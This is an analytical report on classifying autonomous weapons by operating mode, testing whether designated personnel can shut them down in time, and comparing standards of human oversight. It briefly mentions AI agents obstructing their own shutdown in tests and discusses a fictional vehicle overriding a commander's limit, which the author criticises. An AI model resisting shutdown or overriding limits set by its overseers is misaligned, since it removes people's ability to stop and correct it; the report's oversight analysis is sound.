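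Gubrud mainly objects that the semi-autonomous category allows too much. The 2012 directive he examined did not require extra certification for semi-autonomous weapons, so in his view it cleared them for immediate development, purchase and use, even if their purpose was to kill people. The 2023 text still exempts them. Its definitions also overlap, because a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, but semi-autonomous if its makers *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can select its own targets, but whose makers say it is intended to engage only those an operator selects, meets both definitions. For a buyer, ability is the safer test, since engineers can demonstrate it on a test range, while the evidence for an intention is mostly the maker's word.

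### How the Red Cross and the UK draw the line

In a 2021 position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Once a person activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a general description such as the heat and shape of a tank. The user therefore does not choose the specific target, and may not know what it will be or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

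The ICRC and the Pentagon would classify most weapons the same way. Both definitions depend on target selection and the use of force, and neither requires AI. The ICRC's is easier to apply because it describes what the user does not know. An operator can usually say whether they knew which vehicle the drone would hit, and a screener can ask this without deciding what "select" means in software. The ICRC's wording also clearly covers mines, since pressure on a plate is a crude target profile.

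In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a UK House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems proposed defining "fully" autonomous systems as those that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. It proposed defining "partially" autonomous systems as those with varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions such as identification, classification, interception and engagement.

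The "fully" autonomous definition is close to the American one, but because it mentions lethal force, the maker of a gun that shoots down unmanned drones could claim that the gun isn't fully autonomous, since it destroys only equipment. The "partially" autonomous definition is too loose for screening because it doesn't specify who picks the target, which is what a buyer most needs to know. It covers a missile that homes in on a ship the crew chose, a program that sorts vehicles into classes, and perhaps a weapon that does nearly everything alone.

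The British government declined to adopt either definition, or any other. It argued that terms like "autonomous weapon" had taken on meanings beyond the literal one, that states had not agreed on a definition, and that a narrow one could soon be out of date and hinder international talks. These are reasonable concerns for a diplomat, who may not want to commit to wording before a negotiation, but they don't help a procurement officer who has to classify a drone as fully or semi-autonomous this month and can change the wording next year if it turns out badly. The government had also said that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, a claim that nobody outside the ministry can check without a definition.

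For screening, the American test works best if the screener reads "can" strictly and borrows the ICRC's question about what the user knew.

### Classifying each mode

The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticises the US definitions as imprecise because many existing weapons fit different definitions in different operating modes. Its example is C-RAM, a type of system that defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. The observation is correct, but the definitions work reasonably well if the screener applies them to each mode separately rather than giving each weapon a single label.

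Tan's complaint that contractors pick whichever label sells also has less force once the screener classifies modes instead of products. A contractor can call a whole product "human-supervised" with little risk of contradiction, but that is harder when the contractor has to state on a form who chooses the target in each mode.

The screener first lists every operating mode, including those for training, emergencies and lost radio contact, which sales material tends to leave out. Operator manuals and the control software's menus are good sources. The directive requires the controls of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, so a supplier to the US military should have this information at hand.

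For each mode, the screener then asks who or what selects the specific target, and when. "The commander chooses enemy armour" is not a sufficient answer because it names only a type of target. The timing matters because a choice made before launch may concern a vehicle that somebody has seen or one that might turn up.

Finally, the screener classifies the whole system by its most autonomous available mode, and keeps the list of modes with the result.

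The drone that searches ten kilometres of road for targets is a loitering munition. Suppose it can fly for 90 minutes and its maker offers three modes.

In manual selection, the operator watches the video. Twenty-two minutes after launch, three vehicles come into view. The operator marks the last one, and the drone follows it and dives.

In the approval mode, the software spots the same vehicles, draws a box around the last one and proposes an attack. The drone keeps circling until the operator presses "approve" or "reject".

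In area search, the operator enters the stretch of road and the class "tank" before launch. The drone attacks the first thing that matches, which may happen after 22 minutes or after 71. The operator learns which vehicle it was when the drone dives, or afterwards.

| Mode | Who or what fixes the target | When | If the operator does nothing | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual selection | The operator | After seeing the vehicle on video | No attack | Semi-autonomous |
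| Approval | The operator, from the software's proposal | After the software has proposed the vehicle | No attack | Semi-autonomous |
| Area search | The software | When an image matches "tank" | The drone attacks | Fully autonomous |

The drone as a whole is fully autonomous. If the maker adds a video feed and an abort button to area search, that mode becomes operator-supervised, but the drone is still fully autonomous. A version sold without area search is semi-autonomous. Changing only the brochure does not change the drone's classification.

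The drone is classified by its most autonomous mode because the screener has to decide before anyone has used it, and an operator under fire can change a setting in seconds. For its senior review, the directive likewise counts a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. The rule is somewhat unfair to careful users, since an army that never uses area search gets the same classification as one that uses nothing else. That is a reason to record the modes separately and to let a buyer restrict them.

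### Target groups and wide searches

The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A general class or a type, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if the operator selects a column of six tanks and the drone picks whichever is easiest to hit, but fully autonomous if the operator enters the tank's model and the drone looks for one.

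Groups change, though. Twenty minutes after the operator draws the line, two of the six tanks may have left the column, and a fuel truck and an ambulance may have joined it. A practical test is whether the operator could have counted the members of the group and pointed to each one. If so, the group was specific at that moment, and the remaining question is whether the drone attacks only those six or also anything near them. "All vehicles in the village" fails the test unless the operator has seen them all, because it describes a place and leaves the software to decide what counts as a vehicle.

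The same difficulty arises by degrees with search areas. An anti-ship seeker that scans a small patch of sea for twenty seconds and a drone that searches ten kilometres of road for an hour and a half are both looking for something that matches a description. They differ in how likely the first match is to be the thing a person chose, and this probability falls as the area and time grow. The directive sets no threshold in square kilometres or minutes. It requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and geographic area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask for more input. The Department of Defense's 2012 version mentioned only the time, so the geographic limit is an improvement. But the limit restricts where a fully autonomous weapon may operate without making it semi-autonomous, so a supplier's statement that its drone is "confined to a box" is useful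 to know but does not affect this classification.

The Israeli Harpy shows how easily people confuse the two. Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (2021) places it between the upper levels of autonomy because users commonly program it with specific and finite objectives, but it can then loiter for up to two and a half hours. Under the 2023 wording, its classification depends on how users specify the target, not on how long it flies. The Harpy is semi-autonomous in that mode if they program in one radar whose position they know, but fully autonomous if they program in a kind of radar signal and send it to search, even if the objective is finite.

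### Lost contact and locked modes

Jamming is common in modern war, so a drone may often have to operate without its radio link. When the link drops, a drone in approval mode could fly home. It could also finish attacking a vehicle that the operator had already approved, as the "last mile" modules on some Ukrainian drones are meant to do. It would still be semi-autonomous, because a person approved that target. But if it kept searching and attacked the next match without approval, it would have a fully autonomous mode that an enemy could trigger by jamming the link.

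The 2012 text required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost contact would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The corresponding paragraph in the 2023 text omits this requirement. The omission may matter little in law, since a weapon designed to choose new targets when the link fails would meet the definition of an autonomous one anyway. But the old wording gave engineers and testers a precise requirement to build and test against. An organisation can include it in its own contracts, and a screener can ask for a video of a test in which somebody cuts the link before the operator has approved any target.

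Locked software can create a similar problem without any jamming. A maker may deliver the drone with area search installed but locked, then unlock it later with a licence key or an update. Under the directive's wording, the maker could say that the locked version has no mode in which it is "intended to" work autonomously. But whoever holds the key can remove the lock, and that may be the customer. The screener should count a mode as available if its code is in the delivered product, or if the maker has promised it in the contract or on a published schedule.

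A mode that nobody has built yet doesn't count towards a system's classification. Almost any drone with a camera and a decent processor could search for targets alone if someone wrote the software, and counting every such drone as fully autonomous would make the category useless. If someone does build the mode, the system has to be reassessed. The directive's testing rules work in a similar way. After a software change, testers have to look for new "operating states" and do additional testing on each new or revised state. A buyer can ask for the lists of operating states from before and after an update and compare them.

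### Approval by reflex

The approval mode counts as semi-autonomous even when the operator uses it badly. Suppose the software proposes 60 targets in an hour and the operator approves every one within two seconds. The directive's test is whether the operator retains control over the decision to select, and this operator does, because the "reject" button works. If we reclassified the system as fully autonomous because nobody is really choosing, the classification would depend on who was on shift, and the same drone could change category from one shift to the next. It is cleaner to keep the label, record how many proposals an operator has to handle per hour, and assess the operator's performance under the question about oversight.

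Some designs only appear to require the operator's approval, and the screener should reclassify those. If the screen shows a countdown and the drone attacks unless the operator objects within ten seconds, the mode is operator-supervised, which makes it fully autonomous. The classification of an "approve all" button depends on what it covers. If it covers six vehicles on the screen, the operator has selected a specific group. If it also covers whatever the software finds in the next half hour, the operator has approved a class of targets. The screener can identify the countdown using the table's column on what happens when the operator does nothing, and can assess the button by asking who chose the particular target.

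### The V2U: a drone that nobody can classify from outside

Public sources disagree about whether Russia's V2U, an attack drone used against Ukraine, is fully autonomous. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that the drone could use AI to search for and select targets by itself. If it then attacks those targets without human approval, it is fully autonomous by any of the definitions above, but other sources treat its full autonomy as unproven.

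The dispute is hard to settle from wreckage. A drone with a processor that can run image-recognition software could search an area for targets, but it could also use that processor to navigate without satellite signals or to follow a vehicle that an operator had marked. Even a file of target images does not show whether the drone attacks a match or sends a picture to someone and waits. The account from Ukraine's intelligence service deserves weight because the service has better access to the wreckage than most analysts, but it also has an interest in showing that Russian weapons are dangerous and full of Western parts.

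Better evidence would be the mission software, especially its instructions for what the drone does after a match when there is no radio link, or logs from several flights that show whether any command arrived between the match and the dive. Without these, a screener looking at a similar product should enter area search as "claimed, not confirmed" and classify the system as fully autonomous until the supplier shows otherwise. If that classification is wrong, the product gets a closer examination than it needed, but the opposite mistake would let a weapon that picks its own targets through as one that waits for an operator. An organisation buying or funding a drone is in a much better position than an analyst with a wreck, since it can ask the maker to run each mode on a test range and refuse to proceed if the maker won't.

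## Can designated personnel shut the system down in time?

Someone who did not choose a target may still be able to stop the attack on it. With a fully autonomous weapon, this is often the last way a person can intervene, so a supplier's assurance that the product "has a kill switch" needs checking. A shutdown control includes the switch, the people who may use it, the procedure they follow, the signal they send and the mechanism that stops the machine. The weapon keeps running if any of these fails, and the shutdown can be too slow even if they all work.

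### Four kinds of stop

One version of the drone that searches ten kilometres of road for tanks has a video feed and an abort button. "Stopping" that version could mean any of the following.

| Kind of stop | What it ends | What may continue | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aborting one attack | This dive on this vehicle | The search for another target | The operator on shift |
| Disabling the weapon | Detonation or release | Flight, video, navigation | The operator or a safety officer |
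| Stopping the software | Recognition and any flight control that depends on it | Munitions already in the air, copies on other machines | A technical officer, on a commander's order |
| Withdrawing the fleet | New missions by every drone of this type | Drones that are out of contact | A senior commander |

Suppose the drone has mistaken a tractor for a tank. An abort makes it pull out of the dive and resume its search, but half a minute later it may find the same tractor and dive again. Disabling the weapon prevents this, provided the command reaches the fuse and not just the flight software. Stopping the flight software makes the drone crash with a live warhead. If the fault is in the recognition software, forty other drones may have it too, and only a withdrawal deals with them. A supplier who answers "yes, the operator can stop it" is probably describing only one of the types of shutdown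 in the table.

Shutting down a decision-support system does not retract the output it has already produced. If staff have copied forty names from it into a target list, the list still exists, and someone has to notify everyone who received it.

Copies of the software cause a similar problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal controls for AI agents, which it defines broadly enough to include armed drones and any copies an agent makes of itself. It calls revoking an agent's authority the "legal kill switch". Revocation stops a weapon only if the weapon checks its authority before acting and can receive notice of the revocation. The paper also mentions a commercial Nvidia product that runs on separate hardware and can quarantine an agent when it tries to leave its confined environment. Separate hardware is a sensible precaution, since AI agents have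 sometimes obstructed their own shutdown in tests.

### From the person to the mechanism

Designated personnel are named people or posts with the authority, training and access to operate the shutdown control. A good way to check the designation is to ask for the duty roster, which should show who can abort an attack at an awkward time, such as 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and who takes over if that person is asleep, injured or out of contact. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June memorandum that ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, defines a chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", and a shutdown roster needs the same kind of succession.

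The roster should also list what each person may do without permission. Needing a superior's permission to abort an attack adds a delay that product brochures don't include. It makes sense to let the most junior operator abort a single attack, because a wrong abort usually means one missed target. Withdrawing a fleet could leave troops unprotected, so a commander should normally make that decision.

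Authentication lets the machine verify that a stop command came from someone entitled to send it. Without it, an enemy could record a genuine stop signal and play it back later. Asking for a password during a drone's dive would delay the command when seconds matter, so a better design has the operator log in at the start of the shift and the radio sign each message automatically. With this design, however, the drone will reject a genuine command if a maintenance error leaves it and the ground station with different keys, and an enemy who captures a control station may find it still logged in.

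To use the shutdown control, the operator has to see which mode the system is in, what it is about to attack, how much time remains, and whether the link works. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, note that a loitering munition may shift between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. An operator who believes the munition is waiting for approval has no reason to abort. Frozen video can also mislead the operator, because the last image before a link failed may show nothing wrong. The display should therefore show the age of the latest message as well as its content.

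When the operator presses the shutdown button, the signal has to reach the component that carries out the shutdown. In some designs, it may pass through the computer that has malfunctioned. The drone should separately confirm that it has received the command and that it has carried it out. An operator who gets no reply can't tell whether the command or the confirmation failed to arrive, and needs instructions for that case, such as to warn anyone near the target.

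### When doing nothing is enough

An operator has no deadline for stopping an attack in a semi-autonomous mode, because the system needs the operator's approval to attack. A broken radio link also prevents the attack, since the approval can't arrive. According to Tan, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to decide whether the company's Altius drone engaged or aborted once it had identified a possible target. The drone could apparently carry out a whole mission by itself, but in that arrangement it would not attack if the operator didn't respond.

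The protection ends once the operator approves. If a child walks up to the vehicle two seconds later, someone has to intervene, just as with a fully autonomous weapon. A fire-and-forget missile may offer no way to intervene after launch. A supplier of a semi-autonomous system should therefore state how much time can pass between approval and impact, and what an operator can still do in that time.

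In a fully autonomous mode, the operator has to notice the problem, decide to stop the attack and get a command through while the machine continues. A slow operator or an unreliable radio link therefore makes the attack more likely to go ahead.

### What US policy requires

US policy contains several requirements for stopping a weapon, but none sets a time limit for doing so. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires controls with clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions, and feedback on the system's status. These rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but they do not require deactivation to work after launch, so a missile that its crew can switch off in the launcher but not in flight arguably complies.

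The directive's time and area limits apply to what the weapon does by itself. If it cannot keep to them, it has to stop or ask for more input, and if the link is down, it can only stop. Before formal development, officials in the senior review have to verify that the weapon is designed to do this. The directive allows that verification to be waived for urgent military need, but does not extend the waiver to the requirement to stop or ask for input.

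The definition of a supervised weapon requires that operators be able to end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, which is the closest thing to a time limit. That is the right standard, but it applies only to weapons classed as supervised, and officials may still approve an autonomous weapon without such an override.

The "governable" principle fills some of this gap. It is one of five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020, and the directive applies them to AI in weapons. The principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior", so a switch that works only in the factory would not be enough. But a weapon can also need stopping when it is behaving as intended, for example if a ceasefire begins while the drone is over the road, or if the tank crew climbs out and surrenders. A buyer's own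 requirement should therefore cover a change of circumstances or of mind as well as a malfunction.

Outside the United States, the main text is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the US State Department launched in 2023. It calls on states to adopt safeguards against failures of military AI, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. It covers military AI generally, including targeting programs and drones. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but it is not legally binding and has no inspectors. A supplier can cite it as evidence of a shared expectation, but not as proof that a particular shutdown control works.

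The American texts may also change. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the pending update of the directive could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The White House memorandum does not mention the political declaration. It calls for AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A team that reviews strikes and corrects the software a week later might meet that definition without being able to stop a strike in progress. The memorandum also forbids arrangements that let a company disable a system without the government's approval, which makes it harder to give a supplier the power to shut a system down.

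Designated personnel may not notice in time that a system needs stopping if nobody monitors it, and monitoring may be patchy in practice. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although a 2021 departmental memo encourages such monitoring. The department has more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey cannot show how common the problem is.

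### How rocket ranges do it

Rocket launches are a useful comparison because engineers have spent decades building ways to stop a fast machine that may kill someone. Many large rockets carry a flight termination system, which cuts the engines or breaks up the vehicle if it strays off course. Traditionally, a safety officer follows the rocket's track on a map with limit lines that engineers drew before launch. If the rocket crosses a line, the officer sends a coded radio command to receivers on board, which set off explosive charges. The receivers have their own batteries and are separate from the guidance computer.

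Much of the system's speed comes from work done before launch. The officer doesn't have to consider during the flight how many people live under the rocket's path, because the limit lines already account for that. A weapons unit could also write specific abort rules in advance. For example, "abort if the vehicle has a trailer" takes less time to apply than "abort if the target seems wrong".

US federal rules also set a reliability standard far stricter than a typical assurance that a product has been tested. For launches that need a highly reliable safety system, the onboard and ground parts must each have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence.

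Even in rocketry, a shutdown command has not always taken effect quickly. On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the termination system fired its charges, but the rocket took about 40 more seconds to break up. The system would have passed a test that checked only whether the charges had fired.

Many newer rockets carry a computer that applies the limit lines itself, because it reacts faster than a person and needs no radio link. This suggests that in a weapon, the machine could enforce time and area limits while people handle whatever the designers did not foresee.

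The comparison has limits because a launch range clears the ground and airspace beforehand, and usually nobody is trying to jam the radio. Destroying a stray rocket over the sea is nearly always better than letting it continue, but that may not be true of an armed drone over a village. Unlike test missiles, operational ballistic missiles generally have no command to destroy them in flight, partly because an enemy who learned the code could use it.

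### Counting the seconds

A stop command is in time only if it takes effect before the harm becomes irreversible:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to halt < time to irreversible harm*

Both sides of the inequality measure time from the moment the operator could first see that something is wrong. If the drone shows no sign of a problem until it begins to dive, both times start at the dive, even if the software error occurred much earlier.

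Suppose the drone signals a match 400 metres from the vehicle and then dives at 50 metres per second, so that it will hit in eight seconds. The operator, who is also watching two other video feeds, takes four seconds to notice that the "tank" is a tractor. Deciding takes another six, because standing orders require a call to the duty officer. Sending the stop command by radio takes one second, and pulling the drone out of its dive takes one more. Stopping the attack would therefore take 4 + 6 + 1 + 1 = 12 seconds, but the drone hits the tractor after 8, while the operator is still on the phone to the duty officer.

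Noticing and deciding alone take ten seconds, so this design would be too slow even with a better radio. An alarm that cut the noticing time to one second would bring the total down to nine, which is still too slow. Letting the operator abort without a phone call might cut the decision to two seconds. With the original noticing time, the total would be exactly eight, which leaves no margin. With both changes, it would fall to five. The maker could instead have the drone circle for ten seconds after it announces a match, giving the operator 18 seconds in all. This would reduce surprise a little and use some battery, but in many missions it would be the easiest remedy.

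These numbers are invented, but a supplier can measure real ones. The screener should ask for the times of slow attempts as well as the average, since a control that averages seven seconds may still often miss an eight-second deadline. The operator's workload during the tests must also be realistic, because someone watching one screen and expecting a fault will notice it much faster than someone in the fifth hour of a shift.

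Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this failure in a scenario where a weapon selects a target from faulty sensor readings and the operator cannot override it in time. Military planning may leave even less time to stop a mistake. Under the targeting doctrine of April 2026, according to NDTV, AI is expected to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", the time between spotting a target and firing at it.

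Designated personnel cannot shut down some defensive weapons in time to stop the first shot. If a ship's gun in automatic mode fires at a friendly aircraft, the crew may only be able to stop it after the first burst. A screener should record this as "cannot abort the first engagement, can stop later ones" instead of a plain yes or no.

### Multiplying the chances

Even a fast control may fail. Suppose that the operator notices a problem in time on 95 percent of occasions, the radio link is available on 90 percent, and the stopping mechanism works on 99 percent. If these chances are independent, the control as a whole works with a probability of

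*0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.85*

so about three wrong attacks in twenty would go ahead. The supplier's brochure may mention only the 99 percent. Improving the mechanism to perfection would raise the result by less than one percentage point, while raising the link's availability to 99 percent would lift it to about 93 percent.

The multiplication is correct only if a failure in one part doesn't make a failure in another more likely. Jamming can cause two failures at once, by blocking the abort command and spoiling the video that the operator needs to notice the problem. Suppose an enemy jams one mission in ten. The figures below are again invented, but over all missions they average to the 95 and 90 percent above.

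| Missions | Operator notices | Link available | Mechanism works | Shutdown succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without jamming | 99% | 97% | 99% | 95% |
| With jamming | 59% | 27% | 99% | 16% |

Averaged over all missions, the control now works 87 percent of the time, slightly more than the simple multiplication suggested, because some failures overlap. When the operator fails to notice and the link is also down, the two failures cause only one wrong attack. But the average is misleading, because operators need the control more often on some missions than on others. Jamming and false satellite signals can confuse the drone as well as cut it off. If half of the attacks that need stopping happen during jamming, the control works only about 55 percent of the time when operators need it.

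Adding a second radio may not help, because one jammer may cover both frequencies, and one damaged antenna or flat battery may disable both radios. If two links each work 90 percent of the time, at least one would work 99 percent of the time if they failed independently. The screener should ask what single event could disable the video, the link and the backup together, and how often shutdown succeeds when that event occurs.

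### Why a lost link both justifies autonomy and defeats shutdown

When jamming cuts the link to a simple remote-controlled drone, the pilot can no longer steer it, and it usually misses. To avoid wasting drones this way, engineers add onboard software that can finish the attack without the pilot. Jamming then no longer stops the attack, but it still blocks the pilot's command to abort. A radio-controlled shutdown is therefore least reliable under heavy jamming, when this autonomy is most useful.

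Some drones used in the war in Ukraine can reportedly continue a mission without contact with their operators. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the targets on their screens, but according to Tan, each drone could adjust its flight path after losing the pilot's signal, identify and prioritise targets with its own camera software, and detonate on impact. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U can operate where radio control is impossible. If that is right, its makers have accepted that nobody will be able to call it back for part of a mission. These accounts don't show how often links failed or whether any operator tried and failed to abort an attack, which is the evidence a buyer would most want.

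Weapons differ in how long they can operate without contact with an operator. Tan notes that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing contact, but that their operators mostly steered them until the final dive. A drone that searches a road for 90 minutes can be out of contact for much longer and may encounter targets that nobody has seen. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that attacked convoys and retreating fighters without any data connection to an operator, though the manufacturer disputes that they worked autonomously. The screener should therefore ask how long and how far the weapon can fly and attack without contact. At 50 metres per second, it would travel three kilometres in a one-minute loss of contact.

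A weapon can also be designed to require a regular message to keep operating, which engineers sometimes call a heartbeat, rather than a command to stop. If the messages cease, the weapon stands down, so a lost link prevents attacks, as in a semi-autonomous mode. But a cheap jammer can then disarm the whole fleet, so an army that adopted autonomy to defeat jamming will be reluctant to accept this design. A compromise is to require the heartbeat only for selecting new targets, and let the weapon finish an attack that a person has already approved. This matches the lost-contact rule in the Department of Defense's 2012 directive.

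### What the system does when nobody can reach it

If people cannot stop a weapon when its communication link is lost, its safety depends on the fallback state its designers chose, and no fallback is harmless in every situation.

Time and area limits work without a radio link. A timer that ends the search after 20 minutes prevents a drone with a 90-minute battery from looking for targets for the other 70. Jamming doesn't affect the timer, which depends only on a clock. An area limit depends on accurate location data, so an enemy who sends false satellite signals may cause the drone to keep searching after it has drifted into a village outside the permitted area. Neither limit prevents a wrong attack within the permitted time and area, such as a strike on a tractor in the third minute of the search.

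**Returning** works for a drone with enough battery to get home, but a missile cannot return. The drone may regain contact on the way, but it also brings a live warhead back towards its own troops, and an enemy may be able to follow it to the launch site.

Holding fire is the natural choice for a gun on land that has lost contact with its crew, but on a ship under attack it may let an incoming missile hit. The directive accounts for this tension by specifying that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by "never engaging targets".

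**Self-neutralisation** makes the weapon harmless by destroying it or disabling its fuse. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines prohibits drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. A UN protocol on mines, amended in 1996, sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. If the main mechanism just meets its limit, the backup has to disable 99 of every 100 remaining mines. A drone maker could state its failure rate in the same form, but over minutes instead of days.

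Destroying a drone in the air scatters fragments, and disabling its fuse leaves explosives on the ground, where someone may find them. Self-destruction is usually acceptable over open sea. Over a town, it may be better for the drone to fly to an empty field and disarm, if it can still navigate.

For the road-search drone, a reasonable combination would be to stop selecting targets as soon as contact is lost, fly towards home for a few minutes in case the link returns, and disarm if the link does not return. The maker should show what the drone does if contact fails halfway through a dive, because this combination is hardest to follow then. If nobody has approved the target, the drone should break off the dive.

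### Stops that nobody wanted

A shutdown control that is easy to trigger can also be triggered by mistake. Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket was flying normally in May 2017 when safety officers stopped receiving its data and could no longer track it, so they followed their rules and destroyed it. The company later traced the data loss to a contractor's misconfigured ground equipment. It was right to risk losing a good rocket on a test flight with nobody on board, but an unnecessary shutdown of a gun that protects a ship could kill the crew.

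Choosing a heartbeat's timeout involves the same conflict. A drone that stands down after two seconds without a message may abandon its mission because a hill briefly blocks the signal. Waiting ten seconds lets it tolerate short interruptions, but at 50 metres per second it travels half a kilometre before it begins to stop, and ten seconds is longer than the eight available in the earlier example. Operators who lose several missions to false stops may ask for a longer timeout or switch the feature off, so the screener should find out who can change the setting and whether the system records the change.

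An enemy could also try to exploit the stop command. The 2012 directive refers to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the 2023 version refers to unauthorised parties interfering with the system's operation. Both require protection against tampering and cyberattack in proportion to the possible consequences. Authentication helps against a forged command, but not against jamming that imitates the loss of contact, because there is no message to authenticate. The safest arrangement is probably to make temporary stops easy and permanent ones hard. One press by one person should make the drone pull up or hold fire, while self-destruction or a fleet-wide shutdown can require a second person or a separate arming command. A false alarm then causes only a pause, and an enemy who steals one operator's codes cannot use them to destroy the fleet.

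### What a test has to show

A useful test runs from a fault the operator did not expect until the weapon has visibly stopped. The supplier should run it separately for each operating mode and each kind of stop, with the link working, degraded and jammed. In each run, the supplier should record when the fault became visible, when the operator pressed the button, when the command arrived and when the weapon stopped. The buyer can then use measured times in the timing condition and see whether a slow shutdown needs a better display, simpler orders or a faster radio.

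Few suppliers will have run enough tests to support a high reliability figure. A shutdown control that works only 74 percent of the time would still pass ten tests in a row about once in twenty attempts. To show 99 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence, a supplier would need about 300 successes without a failure. Showing the 99.9 percent that rocket ranges expect would take about 3,000, and suppliers are unlikely to fly that many armed drones for testing. They can test radios and fuses cheaply on the ground and run thousands of simulated cases, but they need real operators to test the human part of the shutdown process. If a supplier claims 99 percent reliability based on ten flights, reviewers should record the ten flights instead of the percentage.

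Test results can also become outdated when the system changes. Under the 2023 directive, testers must check after the initial operational tests that software changes have not weakened critical safety features, and a change in how the weapon moves between operating states may require a new test of the whole system. An update that makes the drone dive ten metres per second faster would shorten the eight seconds in the earlier example to less than seven. A shutdown that takes seven and a half seconds would then come too late, even though the abort button had not changed.

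## What makes human oversight effective?

Oversight is effective when people have the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and do change it when the system is wrong. Even an abort button that works in time won't help if the operator mistakes a tractor for a tank. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, call the opposite "nominal human control", in which someone is present mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame. Hardly anyone publicly defends nominal control, but people disagree about what to require instead.

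### Control, judgement or command

Campaigners and many governments ask for "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British advocacy group, brought the phrase into the UN debate on autonomous weapons in 2014. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) lists the elements of the group's later definition: predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) applies the phrase to every AI system used in military operations, which would include programs that recommend targets, such as Lavender. It adds that speed and scale must stay within what users can mentally handle.

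The United States uses a different standard. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. The United States has repeatedly rejected the standard of meaningful human control in international talks, and DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, suggests that it has sometimes read "control" too narrowly, as manual control. The directive also does not cover separate targeting programs.

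Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace control with command. Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. The paper would treat machines as subordinates of this kind. Its main argument is that constant supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and gives up the speed that made the machine attractive.

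The three standards would differ on the drone that searches ten kilometres of road for tanks. If it searches without a radio link, it fails Article 36's definition, because nobody can intervene. The American standard could allow it if the commander's judgement before launch was good enough and the weapon passed its senior review. Meaningful human command could also allow it.

Suppose the drone finds a tank 300 metres beyond the permitted stretch of road. The US directive's time and area limits forbid the attack, but meaningful human command might permit it. In the paper's fictional example, a driverless vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital, and the commander has told it to report any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 percent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves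 afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative. They might object to the drone's attack, because they also want machines to stay within certified bounds. But they offer their model for autonomous weapons too, and do not say which limits a machine may never cross.

The example explains the concept well, but it is weak evidence that the concept is safe, because it is an invented story in which the vehicle guesses correctly. A human subordinate who exceeds an order has shared the commander's training and can face a court martial. The paper concedes that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines. For a lethal system, a screener should treat any limit the machine may override as if it did not exist.

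The other two standards differ mainly on whether someone must be able to intervene during the attack. DiNapoli compares four definitions of meaningful human control and finds that three require this. The fourth, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, requires informed decisions, enough information to judge that an attack is lawful, tested weapons and trained operators. He thinks requiring the ability to intervene is too narrow and conflicts with what states already do. He defines control as meaningful if a human can understand and shape the system's outcomes. People can do so as designers, operators or supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another.

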